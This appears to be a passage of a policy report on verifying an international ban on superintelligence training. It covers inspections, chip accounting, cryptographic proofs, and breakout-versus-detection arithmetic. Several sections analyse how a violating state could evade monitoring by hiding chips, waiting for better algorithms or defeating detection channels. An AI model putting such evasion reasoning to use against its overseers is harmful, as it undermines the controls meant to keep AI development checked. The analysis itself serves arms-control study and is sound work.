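MIRI's researchers modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their proposal requires consensus, which makes an inspection much easier to block. The accused state would also help choose the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Once the Council approved a visit, the state would have 24 hours to open the site. In that time, officials from another country could watch the site and search anyone who left.

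### What carries over to software

Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could monitor them somewhat like missiles or nuclear material, by counting them as they leave the factory, sealing servers and filming the rooms where they are installed. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 other sensors and over 23,000 seals. The technology for monitoring access to an AI data centre is therefore familiar, even if the number of chips is much larger.

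A model is much harder to watch. Its owner can move it over a network, or delete it long before a 24-hour deadline expires. In 2019 IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse near Tehran that Iran had already emptied, but a properly wiped disk leaves no equivalent trace. Inspectors might still find backups, electricity records or employees who remember the project, though a skilled violator could conceal some of that evidence too.

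Managed access also works less well at an AI laboratory than at a chemical plant. A chemical plant can switch off its computers to protect its secrets while inspectors look for chemicals, but an AI laboratory's computers hold most of the evidence. Random selection is easier to adapt because inspectors could choose which servers or saved records to examine. This would limit how much they saw without letting the operator decide what to show them.

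Most AI data centres also serve civilian customers. States want to curb competition over a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses, a general dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. To keep those uses, MIRI's draft would let people run existing models under supervision. Unlike inspectors at a missile plant, which had only one customer, the supervisors would have to work inside a business whose customers expect privacy.

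### Inspecting without seeing the secrets

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that would measure weapons plutonium behind a barrier and show inspectors only a red or green light. The prototypes worked in demonstrations, but no government used them in a real inspection. The owner of the plutonium had to believe that the machine leaked no secrets, and the inspector had to believe that nobody had rigged it to turn green.

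The automated code review that Scher proposes would likewise tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. Companies could adapt existing tools to read the code, but proving to outsiders that the review covered everything remains difficult. If it found any forbidden research, the inspectors would probably have to show other governments the code to persuade them, and the code would no longer be secret.

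Testing a model in a secured facility is closer to practical use. The developer would bring the weights, the inspectors would bring the tests, and both would guard the computers until they were wiped. A company and its own government could do this now with ordinary security. For rivals, Baker and colleagues recommend small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, but in July 2025 they listed building such clusters as an open challenge.

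Cryptography can prove some facts about a file without revealing it. In the simplest method, called a commitment, the developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and gives it to inspectors, who can later check that nobody has changed the file. Programmers have used such fingerprints for decades, but a fingerprint doesn't prove that the company ran that model. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular hidden model produced a particular answer. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo produced one for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Running the model normally takes seconds, so proving everything that a large data centre does is still far from practical. Proofs about declared work also can't rule out undeclared work.

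Building monitoring equipment jointly would address rivals' fear that the other side had rigged it. Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals publish the designs of their devices, examine them together, and scan the finished hardware to check that it matches. Many of these devices did not exist in mid-2025, and nobody had tested them against a determined state. Cheaper sensors might be ready sooner, since some suitable ones may already be on the market.

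These methods could increase how much access a state would tolerate, as the missile sensor did at Votkinsk. But that sensor only had to recognise a known object of a known size. AI inspectors would first have to agree on what a forbidden program looks like, and researchers would keep inventing new kinds.

### Whom companies and governments have let in

British and American government institutes have tested leading models before release since 2024. Companies gave them access voluntarily, so the institutes can't insist on seeing everything. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further by embedding outside evaluators in their companies. METR's review of Anthropic that autumn suggests how such access could help and where it might fall short, since METR saw private data but could not publish most of the best evidence.

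Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, including their source code, to evaluate them. It can do this when it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying, or when it needs to investigate serious risks across the EU. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

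This is the closest American AI companies now come to foreign inspection. But the Commission regulates a friendly market and is not a military rival, and a company that could not accept its demands could stop selling there. The Commission has no comparable leverage over a secret project that sells nothing.

The United States and China have agreed to something much weaker. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue they announced in September was to meet by November. The dialogue's name is misleading, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Both official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents. They are almost identical, except that Beijing calls it an "AI Dialogue".

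On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these practices would not require either country to let anyone else test its models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise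 would be extremely hard to verify, since an inspector would have to observe commanders making secret decisions. Neither government announced that it would admit the other's inspectors.

The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the summit, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, although the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

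Companies have let their own governments, a friendly regulator and outsiders they trust examine their models, which shows that people can examine a leading model without stealing it. These arrangements are little evidence of whether the United States or China would let the other do the same, because neither METR nor the EU has a military that could use what its examiners learned. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is mild for the access that companies have already granted but severe for the access that verifying a ban would require.

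### Sovereignty and searches

The US Constitution would complicate foreign inspections of American models and data centres, as it did inspections for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches and seizures. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection in the United States that the owner did not consent to. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention forbids refusal.

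To get an AI inspection in the United States, China might have to give its evidence to an American judge, who would need to know something about where it came from. Scher suggests international warrants for searching properties, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. Such a judge could restrain foreign inspectors and stop a government from being lenient with its own companies. American courts would probably still require a domestic warrant, at least to search a researcher's home.

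A government could avoid some of this by making consent to inspection a condition of operating a large data centre. Supporters point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant since 1978, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site. But those inspectors work for the country they inspect. MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations, including former AI laboratories. A Chinese auditor working at OpenAI, or an American one at DeepSeek, would be very well placed to recruit spies, and the host would surely watch them closely.

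Other countries would object that American and Chinese auditors could work inside an Indian or Brazilian laboratory, while India and Brazil would have no auditors in California or Hangzhou. The nuclear system has a similar inequality. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections voluntarily and can exclude military sites, but the treaty's other members must put all their nuclear material under safeguards.

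MIRI's researchers reply that the agreement has to reflect where the power lies, and that the United States and China would also submit to inspection. They would offer other members security and access to AI infrastructure, and the Council could later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI. The Netherlands might qualify because of ASML, but most countries have no comparable leverage. Their membership would hardly be voluntary, since if they stayed out they would lose access to new AI chips and still be subject to the draft's penalties.

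An inspectorate drawn from many countries, like the IAEA's, would be fairer and might make the findings more credible. It would also bring citizens of more countries near the model weights, which any of their governments might try to steal.

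## How much must be detected, and how soon

Even an inspectorate that every government trusted would miss some violations, but no arms treaty has required perfect detection. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, wrote in the preface to a 1985 book that total certainty is "unobtainable", and asked instead what scale of evasion would matter militarily. For a ban on superintelligence, the answer depends on how quickly a violator could finish building one and whether other states could stop it in time.

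### From "adequate" to "effective"

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons in the SALT talks of the 1970s, American officials said verification had to be "adequate". The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a capability nobody could attain. They rated adequacy by how confident they were, from "High" to "Very Low".

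Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University wrote in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) that verification is adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. In their view, verification was meant to protect the benefits of the treaty, so the United States didn't need to catch every small breach. It also didn't need proof before acting, because a suspicion was enough to demand an explanation, and an evasive answer would itself be evidence.

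Reagan's officials preferred the word "effective", which sounded stricter. During the Senate hearings on the INF missile treaty, his arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, defined it as being able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation (quoted in Hafemeister, 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

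Nitze acknowledged the limits of his standard, telling senators that no verification regime could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden some missiles, according to Belcher's *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (1988). The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the former CIA director William Colby agreed that they could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but not an effective force. Nitze had given the reason in a speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), saying that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing.

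In early 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type of missile banned by the INF Treaty. Moscow had given them the missiles before the treaty took effect and had not declared them. The Soviets had declared and destroyed 239 others, so the declaration had left out nearly a quarter of the known total. American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they didn't want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. Washington concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. But the 72 missiles hardly outweighed the 1,846 that the Soviets destroyed under the treaty.

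Nitze's reasoning is much weaker for AI. A hidden model needs no troops or bases, doesn't become less reliable with age, and can be tested indoors. A single copy might also be enough to do the harm the ban is meant to prevent. A secret training project is a little more like a missile programme because it needs experiments and a lot of hardware. Other states therefore have a better chance of finding the project than of finding the finished model.

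States can also disagree about which violations are "significant". *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, said Soviet violations were often militarily significant, citing a new missile and a missile-tracking radar. Hafemeister, who had worked on these treaties for the Senate, agreed that the radar at Krasnoyarsk was a clear violation but thought it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. An AI agreement could avoid some of these arguments by setting a numerical threshold for significance in advance.

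### Nuclear deadlines

Nuclear inspectors already use such numbers. The yardsticks mentioned earlier, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, are called significant quantities and set the amount that matters. The IAEA also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and finished the rest of the weapon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets these goals for detecting a sudden diversion:

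| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure unirradiated compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA glossary puts a "high" probability of detection at 90% and a "low" one at 20%, and inspectors usually keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The 2022 edition describes a system in which the agency adapts its inspections and targets to each state.

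In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the physicist Thomas Cochran found the one-month goal puzzling. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so a state could finish its bomb parts well before the deadline for detecting the theft. A month would also be too short for diplomatic pressure to work, because the IAEA's staff would barely have time to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council. An advisory group had proposed the underlying figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran also noted that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied.

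Breakout is a different danger, in which a state openly takes over a plant that inspectors have been monitoring. Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal aimed to lengthen that to about a year for at least a decade, mainly by removing about two-thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and limiting its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. A year was supposed to leave time for diplomacy, sanctions or, if those failed, force. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme, and by early 2023 a Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days.

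Inspectors in Iran could be fairly confident of noticing a breakout at a declared plant, but noticing it sooner would not have slowed enrichment. The nuclear deal therefore limited Iran's enrichment equipment as well as monitoring it.

### The same condition for AI

For a ban on superintelligence, the terms would mean the following:

- A significant violation is one that would produce the forbidden system if nobody stopped it.
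- Breakout time runs from the decision to break the ban until that system exists.
- Detection time runs from the same decision until other states know enough to act.
- Response time runs from then until they have stopped the project.

Verification is effective in Nitze's sense if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

The training part of breakout time is easy to calculate. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. If the forbidden system takes C FLOP to train and the violator has N chips, training takes

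C / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

Suppose C is 10²⁶. A state that seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish in about 29 days. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 7.9 years. The seizure would be obvious as soon as the state expelled the inspectors, which would leave nearly all of the 29 days for a response. Finding the hidden site would probably take most of the 7.9 years.

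Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Companies have probably already trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and none of them is a superintelligence, so that figure is only an illustration. If the requirement were 10²⁵, the seized chips would take about three days and the hidden ones nine and a half months. If it were 10²⁸, the seized chips would take nearly eight years and the hidden ones almost eight centuries. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares the uncertainty to driving towards a cliff in fog. The analogy supports braking early, but it doesn't give inspectors a deadline for detecting a violation.

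The calculation also leaves out everything except the final training run. A violator would need data and working code, and would probably fail several times before succeeding. But it could do much of this work before the breakout, perhaps under cover of permitted work. The IAEA makes a similarly pessimistic assumption about bombs.

Turning the formula round gives a rough equivalent of a significant quantity. If other states needed a total of one year to detect a project and stop it, the largest number of unmonitored chips they could tolerate would be

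10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 7,900.

If inspectors could detect missing chips within three months, they could tolerate the loss of about 32,000. But if the dangerous run took only 10²⁴ FLOP and detection took a year, they could tolerate the loss of only 79. A state could also collect the chips gradually. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up, and Baker's point about patterns of small violations applies to the protracted kind. Inspectors who dismissed 100 missing chips a month as clerical errors would overlook 1,000 within a year.

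### Better methods and the advantage of waiting

Algorithmic progress shortens both kinds of breakout. Estimates of the rate vary widely, but if the compute needed falls to a third each year, the times become:

| Years of progress | Compute needed | 100,000 seized chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 11 months |
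| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 hours | 5 weeks |

The hidden site could therefore finish in less than 7.9 years, because its operators can wait for better methods before they start training. If methods improve threefold a year, they would finish soonest by waiting about two years and then training for eleven months, a total of 2.9 years. If methods improve sixfold a year, they could finish in about two years. If a research ban cut the rate to 1.5-fold, they would need 5.3 years, giving inspectors more than two extra years to find the site.

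Waiting also makes the project harder to find. For the first two years, the chips could run small experiments or stay switched off, so power meters and satellites would have little to detect. Until training began, inspectors would do better to look for missing chips.

### Combining the channels

Suppose intelligence agencies, chip registers and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of revealing a hidden project in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

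1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

The chance of discovery rises to about 95% over the 2.9 years that the patient violator needs. But discovery must leave time for a response. If a response took six months, the project would have to be found in the first 2.4 years, and the chance of that is about 92%. A project that needed only 29 days would face an 8% chance of discovery.

Milburn and Watman made a calculation of this kind about Soviet weapons. A new missile had to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. They thought the real chances of detection were better. They also said a major weapons programme took at least ten years, which left plenty of time for a warning.

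Both calculations treat the chances of detection as independent, but a state with an excellent security service might hide all four stages of a missile programme, or defeat all three channels for detecting an AI project. Suppose that a fifth of secret AI projects are invisible to all three channels, and that the channels do better against the rest, so that each still averages 30%. The combined chance of detection in the first year falls only from 66% to 60%. But over 2.9 years it falls from 95% to 79%, and however long inspectors keep looking, it cannot exceed 80%.

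More channels also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of flagging an innocent state in a given year, three independent channels will together flag about 14% of innocent states. In an agreement with 50 law-abiding members, that would be about seven false alarms a year. The parties could act only when at least two channels flag the same state, which would cut false alarms to about one every three years. But the yearly chance of catching a real project would then fall from 66% to 22%.

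A false accusation can also last for years. In the dispute over whether Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons, American agencies were divided three to three in 1987 until President Reagan broke the tie by alleging a "likely" violation. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on nuclear testing that year, believed politics had influenced the decision. In 1988, American instruments at the Soviet test site gave better measurements, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge. The mistake did not lead to a military strike, but a similar error could start a war if an AI agreement allowed strikes within days.

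The parties could use weak evidence for mild steps and demand stronger evidence for severe ones. A single alarm might justify a question or an inspection, as Milburn and Watman suggested, and two might justify suspending the suspect's supply of chips. This works if breakout takes years, but a 29-day breakout would leave little time to collect a second piece of evidence.

### Is a fair chance of detection enough?

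*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If so, Rotblat's worry about a single missed violation applies more strongly, and "adequate" verification is not enough. Suppose five governments tried to cheat over the life of the agreement, and inspectors had a 95% chance of stopping each one. They would have a 77% chance of stopping all five. That would be an excellent record for missiles, but for superintelligence it would leave a 23% chance of disaster.

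The reply is that inspectors don't have to catch every cheat, because a good chance of detection would discourage most of the five from trying. Nitze said that the ability to detect violations and respond to them deters the other side from committing them. Cochran quotes the official aim of nuclear safeguards, which includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection".

Whether it is a bad bet depends on what the violator expects to win. Let d be the chance that other states stop the project in time, B the value of success to the violator, and L the loss if it is caught. Cheating is a bad bet if

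d > B / (B + L).

If a government would gain as much from building superintelligence as it would lose by getting caught, any chance above 50% of stopping its project is enough to deter it. A 66% chance would deter a government that valued superintelligence at up to about 1.9 times the loss. But a leader who expected it to bring permanent military dominance might value it at nine times the loss, and inspectors would then need a 90% chance of stopping the project.

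Beliefs about the danger matter at least as much as inspection. The *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* talk points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its builders too. A government that accepted this would see nothing to gain from building one and would hardly need deterring. The dangerous violator is one that thinks it can control a superintelligence or fears that a rival is about to build one first. Deterrence may therefore be weakest in a crisis, when that fear is strongest.

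Poor verification can cause an agreement to fail even if nobody breaks it. MIRI's researchers expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk of an undiscovered project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. They think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet. If so, the parties could reassure one another more easily at the start than after several years of secret construction.

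Detection also deters nobody if no response follows. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* later argued that the United States had since failed to respond effectively to Soviet violations, so Moscow had kept what it gained from them. Heritage was campaigning for tougher policies, but the general point is sound. A democratic government might hesitate to impose costly sanctions, let alone attack a nuclear power, over ambiguous chip records.

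### What response would be quick enough?

During the Cold War, a government could often respond to a violation by building more weapons. Milburn and Watman listed the threat of a reciprocal violation among the American options. Matching a violation would restore the balance between two missile forces, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as the ban's supporters believe, a second project would make disaster more likely. The response has to stop the violator's project, and threatening to start a matching one is usually not enough to do that.

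Governments have often been slow to ask about a suspected violation. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, which is critical of the SALT treaties, says that the Soviet Union reportedly first tested its SS-19 missile in early 1973. American intelligence could not estimate the missile's size firmly enough to question Moscow until early 1975. A two-year delay was tolerable for a weapon that took ten years to develop, but it would use up more than two-thirds of the patient violator's 2.9 years.

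If other governments found a hidden site with 1,000 chips early, they would probably have time to demand an inspection, impose sanctions and negotiate over several months. Sanctions alone might fail, as they did against North Korea, so these governments would need to decide beforehand how long to wait before disabling the site.

Sanctions would be too slow to stop the seized data centre. MIRI's draft allows five days for answering questions and 24 hours for opening a site, which together would take about a fifth of the 29 days, without counting the Council's deliberations. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site, which would use up most of the month. An effective response would have to cut the data centre's power, disable its chips or destroy it within about three weeks. After two years of threefold annual progress, other states would have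 about three days. After four years they would have only nine hours, too little time for any government to investigate, consult its allies and attack another country responsibly.

Measures already in place at the site could act faster. A mutual kill switch could stop the chips at once, if it worked and both governments were willing to install one. The milder chip licences that Baker and his colleagues describe would not stop an open breakout, because the inspected state would issue its own licences. Keeping chips in small groups with slow connections would force a violator to rebuild the network before starting a large run. xAI says it built a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, so breakout might take about five months instead of one if a violator had to bring the chips together from storage. But chips in storage can't run existing models for customers.

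### Dismantling the chips

The most reliable way to lengthen breakout time is to reduce the number of chips a state has. A state with a million H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. To extend that to a year, the breakout time the Iran deal aimed for, it would have to keep fewer than 8,000, giving up more than 99% of its chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that existing chips may make breakout time too short. It estimates that if states dismantled the chips and the supply chain that produces them, a violator might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. It does not propose this, in order to preserve the safe use of existing models and because a less costly agreement seemed more likely to be accepted. The paper is optimistic that strong verification, with the political will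 to enforce it, would be enough to stop a rogue state. The arithmetic supports this optimism if a superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP or more and a violator could seize only 100,000 chips. If it would take 10²⁶ or less, the plan depends on governments being ready to use force within days or weeks.

Dismantling would not remove the need for a research ban. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year for the decade, a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ by the end. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could complete that run in three days. Progress would probably be much slower without large clusters for experiments, but nobody knows how much slower.

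It would also make any chips a state managed to hide more valuable. A government that kept 10,000 H100s out of the count could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nine and a half months, and inspectors would have to find those chips while most of the world was giving up its own.
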